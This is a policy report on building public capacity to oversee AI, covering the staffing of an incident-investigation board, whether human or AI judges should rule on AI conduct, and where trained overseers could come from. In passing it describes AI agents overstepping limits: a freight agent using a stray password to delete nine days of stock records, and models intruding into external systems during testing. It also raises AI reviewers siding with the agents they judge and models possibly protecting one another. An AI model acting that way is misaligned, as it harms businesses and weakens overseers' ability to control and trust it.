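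OpenAI's researchers helped METR in a similar way by answering questions and preparing data. But METR needed OpenAI's permission to enter, accepted its limits on scope and let it redact the report. NTSB investigators control entry, scope and redactions themselves.

### How many investigators would be needed?

The number of investigators is

investigators = incidents per year × working days per investigation ÷ 200

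Three people from METR spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 person-days, on a narrow set of questions. A full investigation would also cover safeguards, training and management, so this example assumes five people working for 100 days, or 500 person-days. A limited investigation, which mostly checks a company's own report, might take 20 person-days.

| Type | Incidents per year | Person-days each | Investigators |
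|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 500 | 25 |
| Limited | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | | 35 |

Adding 15 lawyers, managers and other support staff would bring the agency to 50 people. At $454,000 per person, the figure used for the American testing centre, it would cost about $23 million a year, less than a sixth of the NTSB's budget.

Nobody knows how many incidents to expect, and even counting them is hard. The incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, appears to have logged the Meta intrusion twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes it as causing no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes it as harm to property.

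If incidents became ten times as common and the agency investigated them all in the same way, it would need 350 investigators. It could instead choose which ones to investigate, as the NTSB does with road crashes. If it kept to ten full investigations and examined one in ten of the lesser incidents, 35 investigators would still be enough. The number needed therefore depends heavily on how many incidents a government is willing to leave to the companies.

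Incidents also tend to cluster, because companies use similar models and the same contractors. Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the British institute, Meta and Google disclosed intrusions. Five full investigations in a year would occupy 12.5 investigators on average, but 25 at once if they all started in the same summer. An agency could call in outside specialists at such times if it had vetted them in advance.

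### A new board or existing agencies?

Irregular's role is a strong argument for an independent AI board. Three developers investigated similar failures at Irregular, their shared contractor, largely separately. A board with legal powers could have asked Irregular in July for the records of all its clients. It might have made the Google intrusions public weeks earlier, and it could have compared how models from different developers behaved after the same kind of mistake. It also would not have to worry, as METR did, that it might be denied access next time if its report was harsh.

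But a new board would take years to set up and would compete with testing institutes, regulators and auditors for the same few experts. Existing agencies also know their own fields better. A medical regulator investigating an AI system that misread a scan already understands hospitals, and the NTSB has itself investigated crashes involving driver-assistance and self-driving software. An AI board that took over all such cases would have to learn every industry that uses AI.

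The testing institutes already have many of the right technical skills and could lend staff to an investigation, but they are a poor choice to lead one. They may have tested the model before the accident and missed the fault, and developers who give them access voluntarily might become more guarded if the institutes also led investigations.

A board without a firm legal basis can be fragile, as the US has also found. The Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with part-time members from government and industry and no power to compel evidence. In 2024, the board published a highly critical report on security failures at Microsoft. In January 2025, the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The bill to create a cyber and AI review board would revive the idea, but members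 with full-time jobs elsewhere could not do much of the work described above.

A small permanent board seems the best compromise. It would lead investigations when the fault may lie in a frontier model or affect several developers, and lend specialists to other agencies for the rest. It would need a basis in law, the power to make companies preserve and hand over records, and the right to publish without their approval. The 35 investigators in the example would be enough to start, and Congress could add more once mandatory reports showed how common serious incidents are.

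## Who judges the conduct of AI systems, and must the judge be human?

An investigator can show that the freight company's agent used a stray password and deleted nine days of stock records, but somebody else has to decide the consequences. The warehouse case could lead to three decisions, and different people make each of them today.

An ordinary court decides who pays for the warehouse firm's $4 million loss. In the EU, the European Commission decides whether anyone broke a rule, subject to appeal, while in Illinois a court decides.

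The last decision is whether the model followed its developer's published code of conduct. If the code requires the model never to exceed its permissions, but also to finish routine tasks without troubling the user, someone has to decide how to reconcile the two instructions. At present the developer usually does this itself, often after an AI model has scored the transcripts, and no outsider can overturn the result. Anthropic reversed its own verdict on the summer's intrusions within months, so these judgements can be difficult.

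### What training do judges get?

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has trained more than 36,000 judges, prosecutors and other court professionals in 160 countries, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). Few of them learned about AI. A UNESCO official says in Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* that the courses covered freedom of expression and the safety of journalists. Nearly 6,000 people took the agency's first online course on AI and the rule of law.

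UNESCO and the University of Oxford now offer judges a free certified course, which Turkey's higher education council, YÖK (2026), has advertised. Judges and officials from 11 Asian countries attended a three-day course in Bangkok in November 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Judges in Asia join UNESCO-led training on ethical AI in justice* (2025).

AI use has outpaced this training. In a UNESCO survey, 44 percent of judges, prosecutors and lawyers used AI tools at work, but only 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training, according to FAIR-PReSONS, a project at the University of the Aegean. ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* reports a sample of just over 500 people in 96 countries, so the percentages are rough.

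Pakistan has the best-documented programme. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges. One group received JudgeGPT, a chatbot with access to Pakistani law, and six 90-minute evening lectures on how to use it. They used the tool about four times as much as judges who received it with only a general course on law and technology.

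Giving nine hours of lectures to 10,000 judges would take only 90,000 hours, or about 56 judges' working time for a year. But these courses mostly teach judges to use AI tools safely. In the warehouse case, the agent deleted the records in 30 of 100 reruns, and two experts disagree about whether the reruns were realistic. A judge would have to decide what the reruns prove. There seem to be no figures on how many judges are trained to weigh evidence of this kind.

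### Must a person answer for the decision?

The argument for human judges is that someone must answer for a binding decision, that the people it binds must be able to accept the judge's authority, and that an AI judging another AI may share its faults or interests. The first two reasons would matter even if AI judged better than people. *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025) argues that some functions must stay under human authority whatever AI can do, because democratic legitimacy requires it. It adds that the more AI surpasses people, the less able people are to oversee it.

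*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what the decider did, a forum can demand a justification, and someone can impose consequences for a bad decision. AI is weakest on justification. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner points out that the plausible legal arguments a model produces may not be what led to its decision.

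Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on AI, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A company that runs an adult care home had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body, and the arbitrator had dismissed the claim as too late. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award, and calls this the first publicly reported annulment for AI-generated reasoning.

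The Quebec Superior Court found that the two sides had chosen a particular arbitrator and were entitled to that person's own decision. It also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because people often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator may still use assistants, translation tools and legal research software. The court did not object to the outcome itself, and it rejected a separate argument that enforcing the deadline violated public policy, since a higher court had already accepted similar deadlines.

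One reply is that an institution can answer for decisions as well as a person can. Legislatures, courts and public scrutiny already keep central banks and regulators in check, although nobody elects their staff. A court service could publish its AI judge's error rate, compensate people for its mistakes and replace it if it performed badly. Individual judges are often less accountable than this, since most legal systems protect them from lawsuits over honest mistakes. The reply is most convincing for thousands of similar small cases, where an error rate is a useful measure of performance. It is less convincing to a firm that has lost $4 million in a single case and wants an explanation, which an error rate can't provide.

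The other reply is that a human signature may add little. Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, argues that a chief executive's authority becomes nominal when AI makes thousands of smaller decisions that nobody reviews. A judge who signs whatever an AI drafts is in a similar position, and reviewers tend to question a reliable tool less over time. After the Quebec case, Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as invented citations. Such signs will become rarer as models invent fewer sources.

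This is a good argument against having judges sign AI drafts without checking them, but not against having human judges. A court could have judges decide a random sample of cases before they see the AI's draft. If they disagreed with the draft in 10 percent of the sample but changed only 1 percent of drafts in ordinary work, the court would know that they were not really checking the drafts.

### Will the losing side accept the decision?

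Knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the belief that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". If Estlund is right, an AI that knew negligence law better than any judge would still need some further claim to authority over the warehouse firm.

An AI might be able to meet the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's standard for legitimate authority. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. An AI that handled small claims could build up such a record if human judges reheard a sample of its cases and usually agreed with its decisions. Rost objects that this works only while people can still tell good decisions from bad ones, and a far more capable AI could make that impossible.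 People seem likely to keep that ability for a long time in disputes about matters such as a duplicate payment.

Arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it much more than those who don't, according to a survey in the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). Experience may build trust, as the title suggests, but people who already trust AI may also be more willing to use it. The survey covered professionals, not people who had lost a case decided by AI.

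An AI judge is easier to accept when both sides agree to it in advance, as they can in arbitration. A company facing a fine has no such choice. In his lecture, Posner argued for human judges by pointing to close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". If two outcomes are equally defensible, greater accuracy can't decide between them, and the losing side's only comfort may be that someone it can criticise made the choice.

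*Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the assumption that an AI can replace a judge if it reaches the same rulings for the same reasons, because courts do more than issue rulings. A hearing, for instance, may let the warehouse owner explain the damage in public to someone who has to listen.

But human courts also lose trust when they are slow. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 8 in Brazil, 22 in the EU and 30 in England and Wales, according to Mehmood and colleagues. Where a case takes years, the realistic alternative to an AI's decision may be no decision.

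### Can one AI judge another?

AI models tend to make some of the same mistakes, and the AI analysts that METR used in the OpenAI investigation often accepted the point of view of the agents they reviewed. An AI judge that did the same would favour the defendant's agent.

Running the judge on the defendant's own model also creates a conflict of interest, because the developer has the motive and the means to make it lenient. A model from another company avoids this, but that company may gain if its rival loses. With so few frontier developers, it would be hard to find one with no stake in an important case. Models themselves might also share an interest in protecting one another, but this is much more speculative.

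The choice of model can also decide the case. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, gave several models identical cases in which a company would do better to break a contract and pay damages than to keep it. One model recommended breaking the contract 3.9 percent of the time and another 100 percent. Telling the models to act as lawyers made some more likely to recommend breaking the contract and others less likely. Whoever picks the model therefore also picks a view of when contracts should be kept, probably without realising it.

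Human judges have shared prejudices and financial interests too, and courts deal with these by assigning cases at random and removing judges who have a stake in the result. Courts could do the same with models, but if two models disagree as much as the ones in this study, the verdict would often depend on which model was assigned the case. A better safeguard would be to send a case to a person whenever models from different developers disagree. People would also need to rehear some cases in which the models agree, to catch errors the models share.

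### Questions of fact and questions of judgment

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, Schneier (2025) distinguishes questions of fact from questions of judgment. Most people would want the most accurate available tool to decide whether a tumour is cancerous. But deciding the right thing to do, especially when values conflict, remains a question for people. Schneier imagines that people could set the rules and machines could apply them, sending hard cases back to people.

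A single verdict usually involves questions of both fact and judgment. In the warehouse case, the factual question is whether the agent would have deleted the records without access to the mailbox. The judge must also decide whether the freight company was careless to grant that access, which is a matter of judgment because it depends on how much care one business owes another. Schneier's division of work also depends on the machine recognising hard cases, and an AI that mistakes one for a routine dispute will decide it itself.

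Posner and Saran (2025) tested how AI handles this mixture in *Judge AI*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that had been run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide an appeal in a fictional war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

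This result doesn't show which of them judged better. Someone who thinks the law should apply equally to likeable and unlikeable people will prefer the machine. In another experiment, judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. They were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models made none. Posner replied by asking whether anyone would want law students as judges.

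The largest of these studies, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared three models with laypeople, lawyers and judges across about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. The models were also much more consistent than people.

Consistency can be a misleading measure of quality. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model chose sentences closer to the human judges' average than the judges themselves typically did. But a machine that always returned the average would get a perfect score, even if the judges as a group were too harsh. Consistency can also spread mistakes, because an AI that misreads a rule could get it wrong in every case in the country until someone notices, rather than only in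 the cases one judge hears.

*Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about a legal text could lead an AI model to a completely different conclusion. A party could exploit this by wording its claim to suit the model.

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models are far more capable and may well interpret legal texts more reliably. Greater capability is less certain to change how a model balances law against sympathy, because that depends partly on what its developer trains it to do.

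### AI arbitration in practice

AI judges will most likely appear first in private arbitration, because the parties can agree to them. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit that runs arbitrations, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AAA trained the system on the reasoning of human arbitrators in earlier construction cases, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025).

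The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and each side can correct the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits and issues. The parties never see the AI's analysis or draft, so they can't tell how much the human changed.

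The AAA reports that cases finish 20 to 25 percent sooner and cost at least 35 percent less. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Any savings measured before then must have come from tests or unfinished cases.

A rival service, Arbitrus, leaves out the human. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), who built and sell it, say in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. If they are even roughly right, many companies will be tempted to use it, and the Quebec reasoning may not stop them. That award was overturned because the parties had chosen a person and got a machine, whereas Arbitrus customers would have agreed to a machine.

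### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges interpret facts or apply the law, or if it is used in a similar way in arbitration that has legal effects. Recital 61 says that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and is not binding on its own. The duties for these systems are among those postponed to December 2027.

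The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page classifies a system that drafts small-claims decisions as high-risk, even if a judge signs them, because it comes so close to the decision itself. Software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases to judges is not high-risk, and a tool that only polishes the style of a judge's own text is exempt.

A court could use a drafting system labelled high-risk for all its small claims if the system met the Act's requirements, including human oversight. The Act therefore guarantees that there will be a judge, but it sets no limit on how many cases that judge may sign in a day, which is the number that matters most for staffing.

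### How many judges would AI disputes need?

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country of 50 million people has 100 million AI agents, and each year one agent in 1,000 causes a dispute that the parties can't settle, which makes 100,000 cases a year. Suppose also that 90 percent are routine, such as a duplicate order, and take a judge half a day each, while the other 10 percent are serious, like the warehouse case, and take five days each. Finally, suppose a judge works 200 days a year.

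In the alternative system, AI decides routine cases and the losing party can appeal to a human judge. One in ten losing parties appeals, and each appeal takes a day.

| Type of case | Number | Judge-days if people decide everything | Judge-days if AI decides routine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine disputes | 90,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| Appeals against AI decisions | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Serious disputes | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
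| Total judge-days | | 95,000 | 59,000 |
| Judge-years | | 475 | 295 |

AI saves 180 judge-years, or 38 percent. The saving would be larger if the table included appeals against human judges' decisions in routine cases. Having judges rehear 2 percent of the 81,000 routine cases that nobody appealed would take only about four more judge-years, and would give the public a record they could use to judge the AI.

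The saving depends on how many people appeal. If half the losing sides appealed, appeals would take 45,000 days and AI would save nothing, so public acceptance of AI judges directly affects how many human judges are needed. Quick and cheap decisions could also attract more claims. If the number of routine disputes doubled, the AI system would need 340 judge-years, still fewer than the original 475.

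A rise in serious disputes would matter more. If they made up 20 percent of the 100,000 cases, the country would need 540 judge-years even if AI decided the rest. Better tools might help judges with these cases. In the Pakistani trial, courts with a typical share of judges in the JudgeGPT training group resolved 6.3 percent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The same gain here would cut the 475 judge-years to 447. JudgeGPT ran on the GPT-4 family of models, so newer tools could well do better.

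At the EU average of 22 judges per 100,000 people, this country would have 11,000 judges. Disputes about AI would occupy about 4 percent of them if the judges had no help from AI. With a billion agents and the same dispute rate, these disputes would occupy 43 percent of the judges, or 27 percent if AI decided the routine cases.

How much time each case deserves is just as uncertain. The Pakistani judges in the trial decide an average of 115 cases a month. At that pace, about 72 judges could decide the 100,000 disputes, but each case would get little more than an hour of a judge's time.

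Codes of conduct would create much less work. If each of ten developers had 50 disputed cases a year, and three people spent two days on each, an outside panel would need 3,000 working days a year, or 15 full-time staff. AI could sort through the millions of transcripts beforehand. The panel's members would need to be independent of the developers and have the power to obtain transcripts that a developer would prefer to withhold.

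## Where could the trained people come from?

Courts can assign their existing judges to disputes about AI, but testing institutes, regulators and auditors have to find people who understand frontier models. Most of those people work for the companies that build the models. Training programmes now produce young researchers faster than the field can hire them, but experienced people are much scarcer, and public bodies struggle to afford them.

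### Fellowships

In September 2025, organisations devoted to AI safety and governance had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. The true number was probably higher, because the count leaves out many Chinese institutes and university researchers and includes only 75 people from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring problems, found no reliable estimate for 2026.

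People usually enter technical work through a fellowship, spending a few months on research under a mentor. The review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such fellowships in 2026, about twice the number who worked in the whole field a year earlier. Its best guess for governance and policy fellowships is in the mid-hundreds per year.

The best-known technical programme, MATS, trained 446 fellows in four years. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. In autumn, it began moving to three cohorts a year, so it could soon train about 360 people a year if the cohorts stay the same size. Other programmes accept an even smaller share of applicants. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an acceptance rate near 1.6 percent for Anthropic's fellowship.

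In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that about 80 percent still worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. About 30 worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. Clay calls the results preliminary, and they cover only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. If 80 percent of the technical fellows of 2026 also stayed in the field, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than double it in a year, which seems very unlikely. The totals also count some people twice, since 11 percent of Clay's sample went on to another fellowship.

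The number of experienced people who can supervise newcomers sets a tighter limit on how many can be trained. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they had money for junior researchers but too few senior staff to train them. Many therefore hired only people who could work almost unsupervised. Suppose the field has 200 people able to supervise, each can take three juniors, and a junior needs three years to become independent. That gives 600 training places, of which 200 open each year. Doubling the number of fellowships would double the competition for those 200 places but would not increase the number of people who become experienced testers.

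According to MATS, many technically strong applicants for governance jobs don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy, and they can't learn most of this by reading. A few American programmes place people directly in government. The Horizon fellowship has placed more than 80 people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks since 2022, and is placing another 35 in 2026. Its placements last up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 technologists in the programme's 2026 group, all in congressional offices and committees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes a smaller scheme whose fellows work on how the government evaluates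 frontier models and on the safety workforce.

Horizon and TechCongress together supply about 50 fellows a year. That is a lot for congressional offices that had nobody who understood AI. But few of these fellows will test models or inspect companies, and many of those who do will leave within two years.

### People from other professions

No figures seem to exist for how many university graduates go into AI oversight, or how many accountants and safety engineers have retrained for it. Graduates, accountants and safety engineers far outnumber people in the AI safety field, so even a small share of them moving into oversight would make a difference.

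The usefulness of people from other professions depends on the task. To discover that a developer's staff reviewed only 12 of 90 suspicious logins, an auditor has to ask for the full list, pick cases at random and notice when a manager changes the subject. A financial auditor or nuclear inspector already knows how to do this, and would mainly have to learn what the logs mean. Few accountants could learn in a year how to draw out a model's full hacking ability. If 40 percent of the work in auditing 30 developers resembled the login check, 30 of the 75 auditors in the earlier estimate could come from other professions.

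Security engineers are probably the easiest to retrain, because much of their present work carries over to AI. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for AI security. cleverhack lists one recent exception, M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. MATS has also started a residency for up to 30 researchers a year, with salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. Both programmes are small, but they aim at experienced people, whom ordinary fellowships mostly don't supply.

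Academics could work as part-time auditors, much like the experts on the European AI Office's scientific panel, but training would take up a larger share of their auditing time. If methods change so quickly that every auditor needs five days of training a year, training takes 2.5 percent of a full-time auditor's working time, but 25 percent of the auditing time of an academic who audits for 20 days a year. Part-timers are therefore best used for knowledge that changes slowly, such as how a pathogen spreads. Some academics also receive research money from AI companies, which could disqualify them from the audits they understand best.

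Secondments let people work at an institute without giving up their careers elsewhere. The British institute takes some staff this way, and in December 2025 CAISI invited guest researchers and non-profit partners as well as ordinary federal applicants. The drawback is that secondees return to their employers just as the institute has finished training them.

### People who leave AI companies

The most valuable recruits already work on safety at frontier companies, but there are few of them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight.

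On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, asked people at frontier AI companies who prioritize safety to consider leaving. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that the companies' safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. Bengio doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

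Bengio's appeal might not produce overseers, because he suggests that leavers join groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. It may well need these people, but it would be competing with the testing institutes for them.

Nobody appears to publish a count of where leavers go. The individual cases vary a great deal:

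- Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes moving to the independent evaluator METR.
- Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic and then quit the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).
- Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to the British institute, and Simon Möller from Google to the European AI Office, as Transformer reports.
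- Jan Leike left OpenAI with a complaint that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025).

Much of the movement of staff is between companies, as in Leike's case. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by the data firm Zeki Data, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining engineers while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were losing them. Someone unhappy with one developer's safety record can usually find a better-paid job at another developer than in government.

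Suppose 300 people work on safety at the frontier companies, a tenth of them leave each year, and a third of those who leave join a testing institute, regulator or auditor. These organisations would then gain ten people a year. That is far fewer than the thousands of fellows, but these ten could supervise others as soon as they arrived. If each supervised three juniors, they would create 30 training places.

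The main objection to Bengio's call is that departures could make the companies worse. Benton describes former colleagues who feared that less conscientious people would replace them. Outside investigators also rely on people inside, as METR did when Anthropic allowed its employees to share confidential information. Benton answers that the public won't support restraint while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, so somebody has to build credible outside checks. This is a good reason to move to an organisation with access to models and records, but a much weaker reason to join one without access, where a researcher's knowledge of frontier systems would soon be out of date.

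### Pay and hiring rules

Transformer found that recent job advertisements for the European AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, over eight times the top of that range. The UK's AI Security Institute is recruiting for the same skills on quite different terms, set out in its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*.

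| | European AI Office (2025) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $55,000 to $120,000 | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $193,000), plus a pension contribution |
| Pay rules | Rigid scales | Base salary plus a "technical allowance", outside the usual framework for digital jobs |
| Nationality | EU citizens only, with pressure to balance 27 countries | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs |
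| Speed | Several months | Up to six stages of assessment; no published average |
| Starting budget | €46.5 million (about $55 million) | £100 million (about $135 million) |

The allowance is the most useful idea here because it lets the institute compete for machine learning researchers without raising the salary of every official on the same grade. At the institute's top level, base salary is £74,605 and the allowance for technical skill adds £70,395, which almost doubles the pay. An institute that hires worldwide also doesn't depend on one country's supply of experts. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small, and that many of these people move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

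New staff at the British institute still need a criminal record check and basic clearance before they start. The institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, and some posts require more. Its flexibility about nationality probably doesn't extend to secret work.

The institute hasn't closed the pay gap either, since even £145,000 is less than a fifth of a $1 million package. It partly makes up for this with its access to models, computing power and influence in government. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute also has no law to enforce, so its researchers can spend their time on research. The AI Office needs some of its engineers to read compliance documents, which may put off the same candidates even if it paid the same salary.

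Slow hiring also drives candidates away. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates for the AI Office had taken other jobs while they waited. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. If one in ten of the remaining candidates accepts another offer each month, 81 percent are left after two months and 53 percent after six. The best candidates get other offers soonest, so delay also lowers the quality of those who are left.

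Delay is the cheapest of these obstacles to remove because doing so takes no extra salary budget. Nationality rules are harder to change. The EU could relax them for technical posts, but member states may not want foreigners handling a European company's secrets. Location is easier to fix than either. CAISI has an office in San Francisco as well as Washington, so an engineer can work for the government without leaving the city where the AI companies are.

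### Can former employees judge the companies?

Overseers who have never worked at a frontier company may not know where to look, but former employees may be too friendly to old colleagues or hope to return. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* says the AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, and attributes this to a shortage of expertise elsewhere rather than any conspiracy.

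Independent funding can also raise concerns about conflicts of interest. A 1970 US law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in government, and Horizon uses it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a critic who calls it a conflict of interest to put such people where they might write AI laws. Horizon replies that it doesn't pursue particular policies or choose fellows for their ideology, and its congressional fellows have worked for both parties. The criticism is partly fair, because a funder can influence policy by choosing whom to train. But without the programme, some of those offices would rely on company lobbyists for technical advice.

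Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry, and these can apply in either direction. When someone leaves a company to join a regulator, it is better to let them start at once and keep them off their former employer's cases than to make them wait a year. With ten developers of similar size, that restriction makes a newcomer about a tenth less useful. A year's wait would waste much more of their value if knowledge of frontier systems loses half its worth in that time.

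A ban on leaving for industry addresses a different danger, that an inspector will go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. But it also deters applicants, because most would have to turn down better-paid work for a year after leaving. A regulator could pay them during that year, which would cost about $1.7 million annually if 14 of 70 staff left each year and each received $120,000. AI companies already impose similar restrictions to protect their own secrets. According to Fortune in 2025, Google DeepMind was reportedly preventing some researchers from joining rival firms for six to 12 months.

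Disclosure costs almost nothing and excludes nobody, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose a former employee holds $2 million of a developer's shares and now advises on whether to restrict its model. If the decision could move the share price by 5 percent, the adviser could gain or lose $100,000, close to a year's pay at the top of the AI Office's range. Disclosing the holding is better than hiding it, but it would be better still for the adviser to sell the shares or, if the company is private and its shares are hard to sell, to stay out of the case.

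Higher public pay helps with both expertise and independence, because it attracts people from companies and makes them less eager to go back. Giving each of the 71 staff in the AI Office's two enforcement units another $100,000 a year would cost $7.1 million, less than half the €15 million that a single fine can reach even for a small developer. They would still earn far less than company staff, so higher pay can't replace rules on shares and former employers. The best combination is probably immediate hiring, full disclosure, no shares in frontier developers, no work on a former employer for a year, and a short paid waiting period after leaving. Strict bans on entry don't suit AI oversight because it has few experts to spare.

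### What if AI does the junior work?

All these routes assume that someone is still turning beginners into experts. Catalini and colleagues think AI could stop this, because people learn to judge work by first doing a lot of it, and companies that give the routine part to machines no longer need to employ beginners. They call this problem the "missing junior loop".

In their model, the stock of experience S changes over time as

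dS/dt = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1−γ) − d × S

T_e is the time people spend on formal education, T_m on routine work, and T_sim on simulated practice. σ is the realism of the simulated practice, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, δ is the speed of learning, and d is the share of experience lost each year as people retire or forget.

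The model multiplies education and practice, so more of one is a poor substitute for the other. This example uses invented numbers: δ is 1, γ is 0.5, education is 4 and a tenth of all experience disappears each year.

| Situation | Routine work | Simulated practice | Experience gained per year | Long-run stock of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 9 | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| AI does most junior work | 1 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
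| The same, with half-realistic practice | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 45 |
| The same, with fully realistic practice | 1 | 8 | 6 | 60 |

With only one unit of routine work and no simulation, education would have to rise ninefold, from 4 to 36, to keep the stock at 60. Without any practice, no amount of education would produce experience.

The decline is also easy to miss because it is slow. Five years after AI takes the junior work, the stock in the second row has fallen only from 60 to about 44, because the older experts are still working. In the same model, the cost of a human check is inversely proportional to experience, so it has risen by more than a third. Once a government notices, it will still need years to train replacements.

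Some evidence supports the first step, that companies hire fewer beginners. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. More experienced workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. This pattern fits the model, but it could have other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic. Gan found that white-collar jobs centred on producing things were already growing more slowly before 2022. A fall in hiring also doesn't show that the beginners who are hired learn less.

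The MATS interviews are more directly relevant, although they record opinions. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They also said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did, because seniors could see when the AI's code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and produced programs that somebody had to rewrite. If they are right, AI makes experience more valuable but will also reduce the number of junior jobs in which people usually gain it.

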